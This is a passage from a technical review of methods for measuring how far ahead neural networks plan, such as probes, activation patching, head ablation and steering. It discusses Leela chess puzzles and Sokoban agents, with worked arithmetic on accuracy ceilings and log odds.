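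For each agent, the researchers trained a predictor to forecast the next five actions, and counted a forecast as correct only if all five were right. The baseline predictor received the current board and action, and a second predictor also received the agent's *inner state*. For MuZero, this was the line of play its search visited most; for DRC, the memory after every tick; and for IMPALA, the last convolutional layer. The predictors were much larger than linear probes and were trained on up to 50,000 steps of play.

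Access to MuZero's plan raised accuracy from 40% to 87%, and Thinker's plans helped about as much. The inner states of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately. Chung and colleagues suggest that these activations may contain plans, or may just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw picture. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Since IMPALA's inner state helped too, a moderate gain over a raw-board control is weak evidence of planning.

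The result is not strong evidence against planning in DRC either. The agents trained for 25 million steps. Bush and colleagues studied a DRC agent that trained for ten times as long, and its plan representations were still improving after 50 million steps. The researchers also classed IMPALA as non-planning because of its type and its usual weakness on planning problems, without examining its activations for a plan.

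Chung and colleagues got their most accurate forecasts for DRC and IMPALA by simulating the agents, without reading any plan. They trained a separate network to predict how the board changes, ran each agent in that simulation for five steps, and gave the outcome to the predictor. These forecasts were more accurate than even those based on MuZero's and Thinker's plans. An agent with a horizon of zero can be almost perfectly predictable if the predictor can simulate it.

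### The offset probes that missed a plan

The clearest case of a probe understating the horizon comes from Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent. To test whether the agent plans by storing a numbered list of actions, such as left, left, up, right, they trained linear offset probes to predict its action at each step from 1 to 10 ahead. Each probe received the whole memory of one layer, with 32 activations on each of 64 squares, or 2,048 in all. Since there are five possible actions (four directions and staying still), each probe has 10,240 weights.

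The offset probes beat the raw-board baseline by a small margin at most. The square-level probes that recovered the same agent's routes had 160 weights each, 1/64 as many as the offset probes. Someone who tried only the offset probes could easily have concluded that the agent hardly plans.

The offset probes fail because the agent stores what will happen on each square but not when. Suppose the activations on one square represent that the agent will next enter it from the left. In one level, the agent is three squares away and will enter on its third step. In another, it must first walk around a wall and will enter on its ninth. The activations on the square may be the same in both levels. A linear probe for the third action gives them the same weight in both, so they raise its score for "right" even in the second level, where the agent will be somewhere else on its third step.

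To find the third action properly, a probe would have to locate the agent, find the neighbouring square the agent will enter next, and then repeat this from the new square twice more. A linear probe cannot do this because each step depends on the result of the previous one, and the probe computes only a single weighted sum.

Even a probe that could follow arrows would have trouble, because the agent plans several routes at once. Bush and colleagues note that the plan will usually not show which route the agent will take first. The short-term and long-term channels that Taufeeque and colleagues found in a similar agent separate near movements from distant ones, but do not show how many steps away each movement is. The offset probes' small advantage over the baseline probably comes from general hints in the plan. For example, if most planned arrows point right, "right" is a slightly better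 guess at any distance.

Bush and colleagues concluded only that the agent does not linearly represent a numbered list of actions. The offset probes support that conclusion, but they provide very little evidence about how far ahead the agent plans, because probes trained on square-level labels find long routes in the same activations.

Smaller changes to the label also affect the result. Bush and colleagues found that the smallest probes predicted the side from which the agent would next enter a square moderately better than the direction in which it would next leave. For boxes, the direction of leaving was slightly easier to predict than the direction of arrival. This fits the game, in which the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto it. An experimenter who chose the less natural label for each would have found somewhat weaker evidence of planning.

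### Ceilings on accuracy

A perfect probe of a perfect planner can still score badly if the opponent's replies are unpredictable. Suppose that after White's first move, Black has two equally likely replies, and White's best second move differs between them. White may have worked out both continuations completely, but before Black replies, no probe can predict White's second move more than half the time. In general, the maximum accuracy is the total probability of the replies that lead to the most likely second move. If the same thing happens at Black's next two turns, the maximum falls to 25% for White's third move and 12.5% for the fourth, which is the seventh ply. Accuracy would then fall steeply with distance even if the network looked equally far down every branch.

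Jenner and colleagues avoided most of this problem by keeping only puzzles in which a weak network could easily predict the reply. Their probe's 92% accuracy shows that the ceiling on accuracy in those puzzles is high. Cruz's seven-move puzzles were not filtered this way, so their ceiling is unknown, and some of the fall in accuracy by the seventh move may come from Black having a choice of replies. One remedy is to tell the probe which reply Black plays, but the probe then measures whether the network has prepared an answer to that reply, not which reply it predicts.

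The second ceiling comes from counting a line as correct only if every step is. If a probe decodes each of seven steps with 90% accuracy and its errors are independent, it gets the whole line right with probability

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

or 48% of the time. An experimenter who required 50% accuracy would report a horizon shorter than the full line, although each step, including the last, is 90% readable. In the same way, the rise from 40% to 87% for MuZero corresponds to a rise from about 83% to 97% per action.

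Independence is only a convenient assumption. The probe would get 90% of whole lines right if its errors always fell in the same lines, and 30% if no two fell in the same line. In practice, hard moves tend to cluster in the same lines. Razlighi and colleagues' image model found all the player's moves in 38.3% of puzzles, compared with the 33.1% expected if its successes on different moves were independent.

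Results from their video model, which draws a whole line of play, show how much of an apparent decline can come from compounding errors. One version got the first move right in 41.7% of puzzles, the reply in 20.1% and the follow-up in 12.2%. But when the first move was right, the reply was right 40.9% of the time, and when both were right, the follow-up was right 39.5% of the time. Once it had reached the right position, the model was about as good at the third ply as at the first. At the fourth ply, accuracy fell to 17.1% even after three correct moves, though the researchers also counted a video that stopped early as wrong.

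### Nonlinear codes and the wrong line

A network can also store a future move in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Suppose two activations are each either high or low, and the network will play the rook to h4 exactly when one is high and the other is low. No weighted sum of the two activations separates the cases, and if all four combinations are equally common, neither activation alone helps predict the move. A probe with one hidden layer could easily learn the rule.

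In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a one-layer probe on activations recorded after the model's reasoning correctly predicted the next action 50.6% of the time, while a two-layer probe reached 66.5%. The difference could mean that part of the information is stored nonlinearly, or that the larger probe computed part of the route itself. The researchers reasoned that if the probes were computing the route, larger ones should keep getting better. A four-layer probe did not consistently improve on the smaller ones, which counts against the second explanation, although a larger probe can also do worse because it is harder to train.

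Giving a probe more capacity does not always help. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares linear probes with one-hidden-layer probes on networks trained for formal tasks such as tracking nested brackets. The hidden layer raised the score from 0.80 to 0.85 in one network and lowered it from 0.56 to 0.53 in another. *Internal Planning in Language Models* warns that a high-capacity probe can memorise peculiarities of its training data and learn a mapping that the network does not use. Experimenters therefore have to balance the risk that a simple probe misses a nonlinearly encoded plan against the risk that a larger probe computes a plan itself. Reporting results for several probe sizes, each with its own controls, at least lets readers see this trade-off.

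A probe can also decode the network's plan correctly and be scored as wrong when the network plans a line other than the annotated one. Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which Leela assigned at least 30% probability to each of two first moves, only one of which belonged to the annotated line. If Leela had planned the other line through its third ply, a probe that decoded that continuation would be scored as wrong.

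Razlighi and colleagues' video model gives a rough idea of how often a label that allows only one move would reject another good one. After a correct first move, the model's reply matched the puzzle's in 40.9% of cases. Among its legal replies, 51.4% were the best reply according to the chess engine Stockfish, and 63.6% had winning chances within two percentage points of the best. The first figure is lower partly because it counts illegal or missing replies as errors. But about one legal reply in eight was nearly as good as Stockfish's choice, and a single-move label would reject it.

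Sokoban labels come from the agent's own behaviour, which mostly avoids this problem, but they can still be wrong if the agent changes its plan partway through. A probe that reads the original plan would then score lower because it didn't predict the revision.

### Puzzles chosen because the network solves them

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, which probably raises the share of positions with look-ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that a network looks two plies ahead in 20% of puzzles, and that it solves 90% of those and 30% of the rest. It then solves 42% of all puzzles, 18% with look-ahead and 24% without. Keeping only solved puzzles would therefore raise the share with look-ahead from 20% to 43%.

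Using selected puzzles has little effect on a lower bound on the horizon, but it undermines claims about how far the network usually looks. The random-network control does not correct for this selection, because it uses the same puzzles and measures only how well a probe does on an untrained network.

Puzzle selection can also shorten the estimated horizon. Jenner and colleagues kept a puzzle only if every player move was hard for the weak network, and a longer line has more moves that can fail this test. If each move passed with a probability of 40%, independently of the others, 16% of puzzles with two player moves would remain, but only 2.6% of those with four. Difficulty probably clusters within puzzles here too, which would weaken the effect, but the filter still tends to remove the long lines that an experimenter needs to find a long horizon. It also removes long forced sequences that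 are easy to find, where a network might look furthest ahead.

### What a null result shows

When a probe does no better than its control, the result shows that a probe of this form, trained on this much data, could not find this label in these activations. This can rule out a particular way of storing the plan, as the offset probes did in Sokoban, but it does not put an upper bound on the horizon.

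In their other experiment, Chung and colleagues painted one random empty square blue and trained a predictor to forecast whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. For DRC and IMPALA, access to the agent's inner state did not improve this forecast, although it had improved the forecast of the next five actions. The researchers suggest that the agents ignored the paint because it had no effect on reward. The predictor also received the current board, including the blue square, so in principle it could have compared the square with a planned route, but it evidently did not learn to do so. The null result is therefore evidence about the paint and the predictor, but hardly any evidence about whether the agent had a route.

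A null result is stronger evidence that an agent has no plan if the experimenter can show that the method would have detected one. MuZero is useful for this because its search produces an explicit plan. If a probe trained on the same amount of data finds that plan five steps ahead, lack of data is a less likely reason for its failure on another agent. But the comparison doesn't show whether the other agent stores its plan in a form the probe can read, since MuZero's plan is already written out as a sequence of moves. The experimenter can partly address this by trying other labels, layers, recording times and probe sizes. Each failure makes it less likely that the plan is stored in the way tested, but there is no complete list of the ways a network could store a plan.

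## Does changing a represented future move change the present one?

To measure the causal horizon in the knight puzzle, researchers have to change what Leela represents about the rook's move to h4 while leaving almost everything else unchanged. The main method is to copy in activations from a second position.

### Swapping one square's activations

*Activation patching* uses two positions that differ only slightly, the original (*clean*) and an altered version (*corrupted*). In the knight puzzle, Jenner and colleagues altered the square h6. That square must be empty in the clean position, because the rook on h4 gives check along the h-file to the king on h8, so the alteration must add a piece there. The added piece blocks the check, so the rook move is no longer checkmate and the knight sacrifice loses its purpose.

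The test then has four steps:

1. Run Leela on the corrupted position and save its activations.
2. Run Leela on the clean position, but pause after one layer, say the tenth.
3. Replace the 768 activations on one square, say h4, with the saved ones from the same square and layer.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the knight move's probability with its probability in an ordinary clean run.

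Swapping the activations on h4 between the two positions is more selective than erasing them, because it preserves facts that hold in both positions, such as that h4 is empty. Since the square is empty in both, its activations are identical at the input, and swapping them there would do nothing. Any difference after layer 10 comes from information that the network has brought over from h6.

The swap therefore only partly addresses the objection that erasing h4 would also break a simple rule of thumb. The two positions differ in whether the line from h4 to the king is open, which is a fact about the present board. If a network sacrificed on g6 whenever such a line was open, its confidence in the sacrifice would also drop after the swap, even if it had never computed the rook move.

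### Choosing the altered position

The result depends heavily on the choice of corrupted position. If the two positions were very different, activations would differ almost everywhere and swapping them would reveal little about look-ahead. A network could also reject the knight move without looking ahead if the change were obvious, such as a new enemy pawn attacking g6.

Jenner and colleagues automated the choice with the same weak network that they had used to filter the puzzles. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving one other piece to an empty square. They kept a candidate only if it met three conditions:

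- Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10%.
- The weak network's log odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2.
- Leela's value output did not rise by more than 0.1, since a large rise often means that some other move has become extremely good.

From the remaining candidates, they chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. Leela gives the correct move a probability of at least 50% in every clean puzzle, so each alteration lowers Leela's log odds by at least 2.2, while the weak network's probabilities hardly change.

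This procedure filters out rules of thumb that the weak network has also learned. But Leela has almost 300 times as many parameters, and it may have learned more elaborate rules of thumb that the procedure can't filter out.

### Log odds and probabilities

If a move has probability *p*, its log odds are

log odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Lowering the log odds by 1.88 divides the odds by *e*^1.88, or about 6.6. A move at 50% has odds of 1 to 1, which become 1 to 6.6, or 13%. The same reduction has a different effect on the probability when the network starts out more confident:

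| Probability before | After a reduction of 0.55 | After 1.5 | After 1.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 18% | 13% |
| 90% | 84% | 67% | 58% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 94% |

Researchers can use log odds to compare puzzles in which Leela gives one move a slightly higher probability than the others with puzzles in which it gives one move a probability near 100%. A large reduction in log odds does not always change the move Leela plays. For example, if Leela gives the knight move a probability of 99%, reducing its log odds by 1.88 still leaves it far ahead of every alternative.

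### The third move's square

Across the 22,500 puzzles, swapping the activations on the third move's target square after layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88 (±0.04). Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares left after excluding the first move's target, the third move's target and the altered square. These maxima averaged only 0.55 (±0.01). This is a demanding comparison because it sets the effect of a single square against the largest of 61 effects.

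The square that matters most also changes from layer to layer. In early layers it is the altered square, since nothing else differs yet. In the middle layers it is the third move's target, and in the late layers it is the first move's target, where Leela computes that move's score. In the knight puzzle, the information moves from h6 to h4 to g6.

If the swap changed only the represented rook move, the planning horizon is at least two plies in at least some of these puzzles. The open-line rule above is one reason for caution about that condition. The other is that the swap creates a combination of activations that may never occur in normal play, because h4 carries information from a position with a blocked file while h6 still shows an empty square. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often push activations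 outside their natural range. This can be harmless, but it can also activate circuits that are normally inactive, making it seem that the network uses a mechanism it doesn't.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) also cites a result by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patching estimates include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations. Small changes to the board help keep that distance small. But the clean and corrupted activations probably differ more on h4 than on most of the 61 comparison squares, so part of the gap between 1.88 and 0.55 could come from a larger change in activations. A random change of the same size on h4 would be a useful control.

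Jenner and colleagues put corrupted activations into a clean run, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls *noising*. Noising identifies activations that are necessary for the original behaviour. The opposite procedure, *denoising*, puts clean activations into a corrupted run and identifies those that are sufficient to restore the behaviour. In the knight puzzle, a researcher would run Leela with h6 blocked, insert the clean activations on h4, and see whether the knight move recovers. The two procedures can give different results if, for example, Leela keeps the same information on two squares. Noising either square alone might then have little effect, while denoising either one might restore the move.

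### From the third move back to the first

Patching shows that information stored at h4 matters for a move to g6, but not how that information gets from h4 to g6. Leela's attention heads move information between squares. Each head has an *attention entry* for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, and the entry sets how strongly the head passes information from one square to the other.

Jenner and colleagues first patched the output of one head at a time. The 12th head in the 12th layer, L12H12, which they used as the model for their probe, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the highest of its 4,096 entries was the one from the third move's target to the first move's target.

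They then set only this entry to zero. For the knight puzzle, this amounts to cutting one connection from h4 to g6. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 18%. Leela has about 1.5 million attention entries, and zeroing the other 4,095 in the same head did much less damage.

This intervention needs no corrupted position, so its result doesn't depend on how the experimenters chose one. The result also fits the patching experiments, in which the third move's square stops mattering at about the layer where L12H12 passes its information on. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one.

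L12H12 is only part of the mechanism. In nearly nine puzzles out of ten, cutting the connection causes a reduction of less than 1.5. When Cruz patched the heads in three-move puzzles where the opponent captures on the first move's square, L12H12 again had the largest effect, but the reduction was only 0.73. In the 17% of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, the pattern reverses, and zeroing the other 4,095 entries does more damage than zeroing this one. The head may have another function in those positions.

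### What the rook could do from h4

Neither experiment fully rules out that h4 holds only a fact about the present board. A further test depends on which piece will arrive at h4. Many of Leela's heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. By inspecting them, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among the network's 360.

They guessed that Leela uses these heads partly to work out what a piece could do from its future square. If the third move puts a rook on h4, rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would then attack. To test this, they zeroed every entry leading out of the third move's target square, but only in heads for the piece that makes the move. They kept the entry to the square the piece comes from (d4 in the knight puzzle). Leela could therefore still compute that the rook can reach h4,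 but would have trouble computing what it could do from there.

This test used only puzzles with more than three moves, so that the third move would have further consequences to work out. The knight puzzle is too short to qualify. In 60% of the puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other piece types, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect.

I think the comparison between piece types is the best evidence against a simple rule about h4.

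The rook is not on h4 yet, so a rook's lines of attack from that square matter only if a rook is going to move there. A rule of thumb such as "sacrifice if a rook on h4 would attack the king" could still use those lines, but that rule already includes a little look-ahead.

The experiment leaves the lower bound on the horizon at two plies and does not extend it to a fourth or fifth move. Blocking the rook heads removes information about everything after the third move, but it doesn't identify any particular later move that Leela had represented. Jenner and colleagues tested no move later than the third, and they found no comparable effect for the opponent's reply. Sandmann and colleagues later found similar patterns in puzzles that Leela fails to solve.

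### Writing a new plan into a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, researchers can write in a different plan instead of borrowing activations from another position. In the single-square probes of Bush and colleagues, the weights *w_k* for a label, such as "the agent will next enter from the left", also serve as a direction in which to push the activations. If *g* is the agent's memory at one square, the intervention replaces it with

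*g′* = *g* + *w_k*

The probe's score for the label then becomes

*w_k* · *g′* = *w_k* · *g* + *w_k* · *w_k*

The last term is a sum of squares, so this *steering* always raises the probe's score. But it changes the agent's behaviour only if the agent uses the same activations as the probe.

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In one set, the agent must walk to the part of the board that contains the boxes. In the other, three boxes stand next to their targets and the agent must push a fourth along one of the two routes. They designed 25 levels of each kind, then rotated and reflected them to get 200 of each. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

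To steer the agent onto the long route, they added the direction for "never" to the squares of the short route at every time step. They also added the direction for the move onto the long route at that route's first square, or at the box's starting square, until the agent had made that move. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random directions of similar size. The table gives the average success rates over five probes or five random directions.

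| Route | Direction added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | From trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path | From trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random directions did surprisingly well on the agent's path. The standard deviation of their success rates at layer 3 was 37.9 percentage points, so at least one of the five must have worked in more than half of the levels. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance along the short route can sometimes make the agent avoid it, leaving only the long one. The box result at layer 3 is easier to interpret because the random directions rarely worked there and their success rates varied much less.

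These success rates show that the agent acts on the information the probes decode. They give little evidence of how far ahead it plans, because the experimenters altered near and distant squares of the short route together, and the changes to the nearest squares may account for the whole effect.

### A later step that changes an earlier push

Another set of levels separates the present move from a later one. Each has a corridor with a target at its entrance, a box beside that target, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto the entrance target is tempting, but it seals the corridor and makes the level impossible, so the agent must push the box aside and then walk in. Unaided, the agent solves none of the 200 levels, but it solves the vast majority if given enough thinking steps first.

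Bush and colleagues tried to replace the thinking steps with a single part of a plan. They added the activation direction for the agent stepping into the corridor at the entrance square, and repeated this until the agent moved the first box. This worked well at the second layer, where the agent pushed the box out of the way and solved levels it otherwise fails. Adding the direction for the correct push itself at that layer worked no better than adding a random direction.

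In this experiment, changing the agent's representation of a later step, entering the corridor, altered the earlier push. This is close to a direct test of the causal horizon, and it gives a lower bound above zero. The bound is small because the entrance is next to the box, so the agent may step onto it immediately after the push. Some corridors are long, but their length does not count toward the horizon because the experimenters always wrote the new step at the entrance.

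### When a weak tool makes a plan look inert

Steering can also fail when the agent does use the plan. Bush and colleagues multiplied their directions by different strengths and found that steering succeeded less often when the strength was too low or too high. A change that is too small leaves the plan as it was, and one that is too large pushes the activations outside their usual range. Writing the new route into extra squares helped at low strengths and hurt at high ones. Leaving out the "never" directions also lowered the success rate, much more for the agent's path than for the box's.

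Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2024 that they needed a more precise method to get an effect on standard difficult levels. Let *h* be the activations, *p* the probe's weights for the desired direction, and *α* the score that the experimenter wants the probe to give. Their intervention makes the smallest change that raises the score to *α*:

*h′* = *h* + *p* × max(0, *α* − *h* · *p*) / (*p* · *p*)

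If the score is already high enough, the intervention adds none of *p*. Otherwise, it adds just enough to make up the difference. It also sets the scores for the other directions to zero.

For each box, they tried the three directions that the agent had not chosen. Steering with the box probe worked in 49.3% of all attempts. Because the agent often resisted pushes that would leave a box stuck, they also calculated a best-case score, which counts a success if any of the three directions works without leaving a box stuck. This score was 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the average success rate was only 7.1% and the best-case score was 20.7%, although the probe predicted those movements fairly well, with an F1 score of 72.3%.

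From these results alone, a researcher might conclude that the agent represents its own route but mostly ignores it. The later study of path channels by Taufeeque and colleagues suggests that much of the problem was the tool. Using the same trained network, they altered the channels that they had identified by eye, and measured how often this made the agent take a different action of their choice:

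| Movement | Altered through channels | Altered through probe directions |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent | 53.2% | 20.7% |

The channels worked more than twice as often as the probes for the agent's movements, but for boxes the difference is within the margins of error. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes give weight both to the path channels and to other channels that merely correlate with them.

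This weakens the intervention. Suppose ten channels rise and fall together, but the agent uses only one of them to choose its action. A probe that gives all ten the same weight predicts the action well. To raise the probe's score by a given amount, the experimenter changes all ten equally, so the channel the agent uses gets only a tenth of the change it would get if the probe had used that channel alone. A stronger intervention compensates, but it also pushes the other nine channels further from their usual values.

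Level difficulty may explain part of the gap between the probe and channel scores, because the probe scores come from the 2024 experiments on the hard levels, while the channel scores come from a separate set of 10,000 time steps. The 53.2% also probably understates how much the agent uses the path channels for its own movements. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, those channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the researchers did not exclude the cases when it was.

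Bush and colleagues' 98.8% is consistent with the 20.7% because the two experiments differed. Bush and colleagues used a different agent and simple levels with a complete alternative route, and they repeatedly altered several squares. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to force individual moves in hard levels, where the alternative was often bad.

### From an effect to a horizon

The interventions that succeed most often can be the least informative about the planning horizon. Taufeeque and colleagues succeeded about 99% of the time when they altered the channels that hold the agent's immediate next action, but an agent that plans zero steps ahead would also need such channels.

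To measure a causal horizon, researchers must apply the same intervention to the represented move at each future step and compare its effect with that of a control of equal size, such as a change in a random direction on the same square. As with probes, the horizon is the furthest step at which the intervention's effect exceeds the control's by a chosen margin.

For each distance *n*, the experimenter needs positions where changing the represented move at step *n* should change the network's present move. If two routes start with the same five moves, changing the sixth should not alter the first, however far ahead the agent plans. The experimenter must also leave the representations of nearer steps unedited, and a probe can check whether they have changed by the time the agent acts.

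The Sokoban levels could be adapted for this by putting a fork next to the agent. An experimenter could then write "never" on a single square of the shorter branch, two steps away at first, then five, ten and twenty. If the agent's first step changed when the square was ten steps away but not when it was twenty, the causal horizon in those levels would be at least ten. The failure at twenty would not show that the horizon is shorter than twenty.

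The test has to measure the effect on the *present* action, because losing a plan can cause later failures for a different reason. Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly cleared the information that the path channels carry from one time step to the next, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the non-path channels reduced it by 10.5%. The agent clearly needs its stored plan, but it might need a distant step only when that step comes due. Clearing the step early would then make the agent fail later without affecting what it does now.

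None of the Sokoban studies intervened at a full series of distances. The 2024 probe could read box movements up to 50 steps ahead, but the interventions altered only the current square of the box or agent, and so tested the next move. The later study compared distances only for prediction. Cruz came closest, in chess, by patching the squares of the third, fifth and seventh moves.

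## Why do interventions detect some future moves and miss others?

Swapping the activations on the third move's target square often makes Leela much less likely to play the right first move. Cruz repeated this test on the target squares of the fifth and seventh moves. The effects ranged from strong to barely visible, depending on the pattern of captures in the line. When the opponent's moves landed on squares not shared with other moves, swapping the activations there had no clear effect, even though probes could decode the moves.

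### Sorting puzzles by square

Cruz labels each puzzle by numbering its target squares in order of appearance. The knight puzzle is 112 because the knight lands on g6, the pawn captures it there, and the rook moves to a new square. If the three moves had gone to three different squares, the puzzle would be 123.

Three sets of five-move puzzles show how much the pattern matters:

| Set | What happens | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
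|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent captures the piece that made the first move, then the piece that made the third | Strong |
| 11234 | The opponent captures the first piece, and every later move goes to a new square | Moderate |
| 11233 | The opponent captures the first piece, and the fifth move captures the piece that has just made the fourth | Weak |

The effect for the third move follows the same order, strongest in 112, weaker in 123 and weakest in 122. Cruz suggests that Leela handles the player's third, fifth and seventh moves with similar mechanisms. The attention head L12H12 mostly fits this idea. In 11223 it carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's, and in 11234 it does so more weakly. In 11233 it mostly connects the third move's square to the first's. Exceptions include 12334, where Cruz expected the head to carry information from the fifth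 move's square, but it mostly carried information from the third's.

Patching the seventh move's square has only a small effect in most sets, in line with Cruz's weak probe results for that move.

Averaging over all puzzles would hide the longest horizons. Suppose that patching the fifth move's square lowers the log odds by 1.0 in a tenth of the puzzles and by 0.1 in the rest. The average drop is 0.19, so a researcher who required a drop of at least 0.5 would report that the fifth move doesn't matter. Sorting the puzzles into sets avoids this problem, but among dozens of sets a few will show strong effects by chance. Cruz analysed only sets with at least 50 puzzles, and the same order appears in sets that begin differently, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

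The choice of attention head matters in the same way. Patching another head, L12H17, has a strong effect in sets 11222 and 12223, while patching L12H12 has almost none. L12H12 is more important in lines that lead to checkmate, and L12H17 in lines that don't. In sets 122 and 123, no single head has a strong effect, so a test built around one head would find little.

Jenner and colleagues had already found weaker effects in the 17% of their puzzles where the first two moves have different targets. They suggest that some of the components they identified may specialise in sacrifices. If so, Leela may use other components in those puzzles, and the weaker effects are poor evidence that it looks less far ahead. The team also checked whether L12H12 sends information from the third move's square to the reply's square instead. Blocking that connection had even less effect than blocking the one to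 the first move's square.

### The opponent's missing moves

In a 112 puzzle, the first move and the reply share a square, so patching that square cannot show which move matters. Separating their effects requires puzzles in which the reply has its own square, and Jenner and colleagues' set contains about 3,800 of these. Neither they nor Cruz found a significant direct effect for the reply's square. Cruz also found none for the fourth move's square when it was separate from the others. Yet in set 12345, Cruz's probes decoded the opponent's moves with high accuracy.

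It is odd that patching does not detect the opponent's reply in a network that looks ahead. In the knight puzzle, the rook gives checkmate only because Black's pawn has left the h-file to take the knight. Either Leela uses the reply in a way that patching misses, or it works out the third move from the first without using the reply.

A formula helps to separate the possibilities. Let *h* be the activations on the reply's square in the original position, *h′* the activations there in the altered position, and *s* the sensitivity of the first move's log odds to each activation. For small changes,

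effect of patching ≈ *s* · (*h′* − *h*)

A probe can detect the reply if *h* contains information about it. Patching also requires the two positions to differ on that square in a way that affects the first move.

One guess from Jenner and colleagues is that the second move has no clear effect because the reply may be obvious, since they kept only puzzles in which a much weaker network could find it. But they didn't filter the fourth move this way, and it also has no clear effect. Cruz dropped the filter for the second move too in the seven-move puzzles. Leela would also have to take a reply into account even if it were obvious.

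**The altered position leaves the reply unchanged.** Jenner and colleagues chose alterations that spoil the first move, without requiring them to change the reply. In the knight puzzle, a piece on h6 stops the checkmate, but Black can still take the knight with the pawn. Leela may represent the reply almost identically in both positions, so that *h′* − *h* is close to zero.

**Losing the reply does not make the first move worse.** This is Jenner and colleagues' other guess, and it follows from how chess works. The opponent picks the reply that is worst for the player, so

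value of the first move = the lowest value among the opponent's replies

Suppose Black has two replies, which leave White with winning chances of 90% and 95%. If a patch stops the network from considering the first reply, the value of White's move rises from 90% to 95%. To lower the value, the patch would have to introduce a stronger reply, which might well land on a different square.

**The information is on other squares.** Researchers patch one square at a time, so they can miss information that Leela spreads over several. The probe does not show that the information is on the reply's square, because it compares the activations on each candidate square with those on the first move's square. It could succeed even if only the first move's square held information about the reply, as long as the activations on each candidate square identified that candidate's position on the board.

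There is some evidence that information about the opponent's options can influence a move from somewhere other than the reply's own square. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the computation of a newer Leela network into simpler components. In one position, White's queen can give checkmate by capturing on h7, and the network's assessment of that capture includes information about which squares Black's rook on f7 defends. This evidence comes from a case study of a different network.

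**Leela may have already moved the information.** If Leela copied the reply to another square in layer 6, patching the original square before layer 6 should still have an effect. Cruz patched every layer, so one early transfer cannot explain the result. Gradual copying could explain it, because some of the information would already be on other squares at every layer. The probes generally work best around layer 13, when Leela's choice of move is mostly fixed, so they may partly detect information left over from making that choice.

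Interventions may miss some future moves because later layers compensate for the change. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites a finding by McGrath and colleagues that when researchers disable one component of a language model, normally inactive components can take over its work. Something similar could happen in Leela, because patching one square leaves the rest of the board intact, and later layers could work out the reply again. An obvious reply would be the easiest to recover, so obviousness and compensation may both contribute to a miss.

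The unchanged reply and the opponent's choice of the worst outcome are the first explanations to rule out, because they come from the design of the test and require no special assumptions about how Leela stores moves.

A single experiment could distinguish between most of the explanations. Researchers would choose puzzles in which the reply has its own square, then alter each position so that Black's best reply to the same first move changes, in some cases to a stronger reply and in others to a weaker one. They would then patch the squares of the old and new replies, separately and together, at every layer, and use a probe to check that the represented reply had changed.

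| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The reply is obvious | Patching matters only when the weak network misses the reply |
| The old alterations left the reply unchanged | Patching matters once the reply changes |
| Losing a reply does no harm | Stronger replies make the first move less likely, and weaker ones do not |
| The information is on several squares | Patching a group of squares has an effect that no single square has |
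| Leela copies the information gradually | Patching the old and new locations together has an effect that neither has alone |
| Later components compensate | A probe reads the original reply again a few layers after the patch |

### Two lines at once

All these experiments follow one line of play. To test whether Leela represents more than one, Cruz used the 609 puzzles, out of about four million, that met several conditions. Leela had to split its probability between two first moves and give each following move in both lines at least 70% probability. The two lines had to use different squares, and the principal variation could not end in checkmate. One line had to be the puzzle's solution, so the other is objectively worse, although Leela rates the two similarly.

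Patching the first move's square in one line consistently raised the odds of the other line's first move, and patching the third move's square often did too. Cruz shows results for sets of 36 to 111 puzzles each, and the shifts are smaller than in puzzles with one line.

Cruz says the network often switches to the other line, but reports shifts in odds rather than how often the preferred move changed. A small shift can reverse the order of the two moves when Leela gives them 40% and 35%, but at 60% and 30%, the ratio between them has to more than halve.

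The result shows that Leela represents later moves in at least two lines, and that both affect its present choice. It does not show that Leela compares the lines internally. Let *a* and *b* be the raw scores of the two first moves, and let *r* stand for the combined contribution of all other moves. After the softmax, the probability of the first line's move is

P(A) = *e*^*a* / (*e*^*a* + *e*^*b* + *r*)

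If patching the second line lowers *b*, the probability of A rises even if *a* stays the same. Cruz's result would therefore appear even if Leela scored the two lines separately. A better test of internal comparison would check whether *a* itself changes.

The evidence about the mechanism is consistent with the network scoring each line separately. L12H12 mostly moves information within lines, not between them. Lin and colleagues also found that the computations for different candidate moves run largely in parallel. The main exception comes from positions that Cruz built by hand, in which two different first moves both lead to checkmate. In those positions, L12H12 also connected squares across the two lines.

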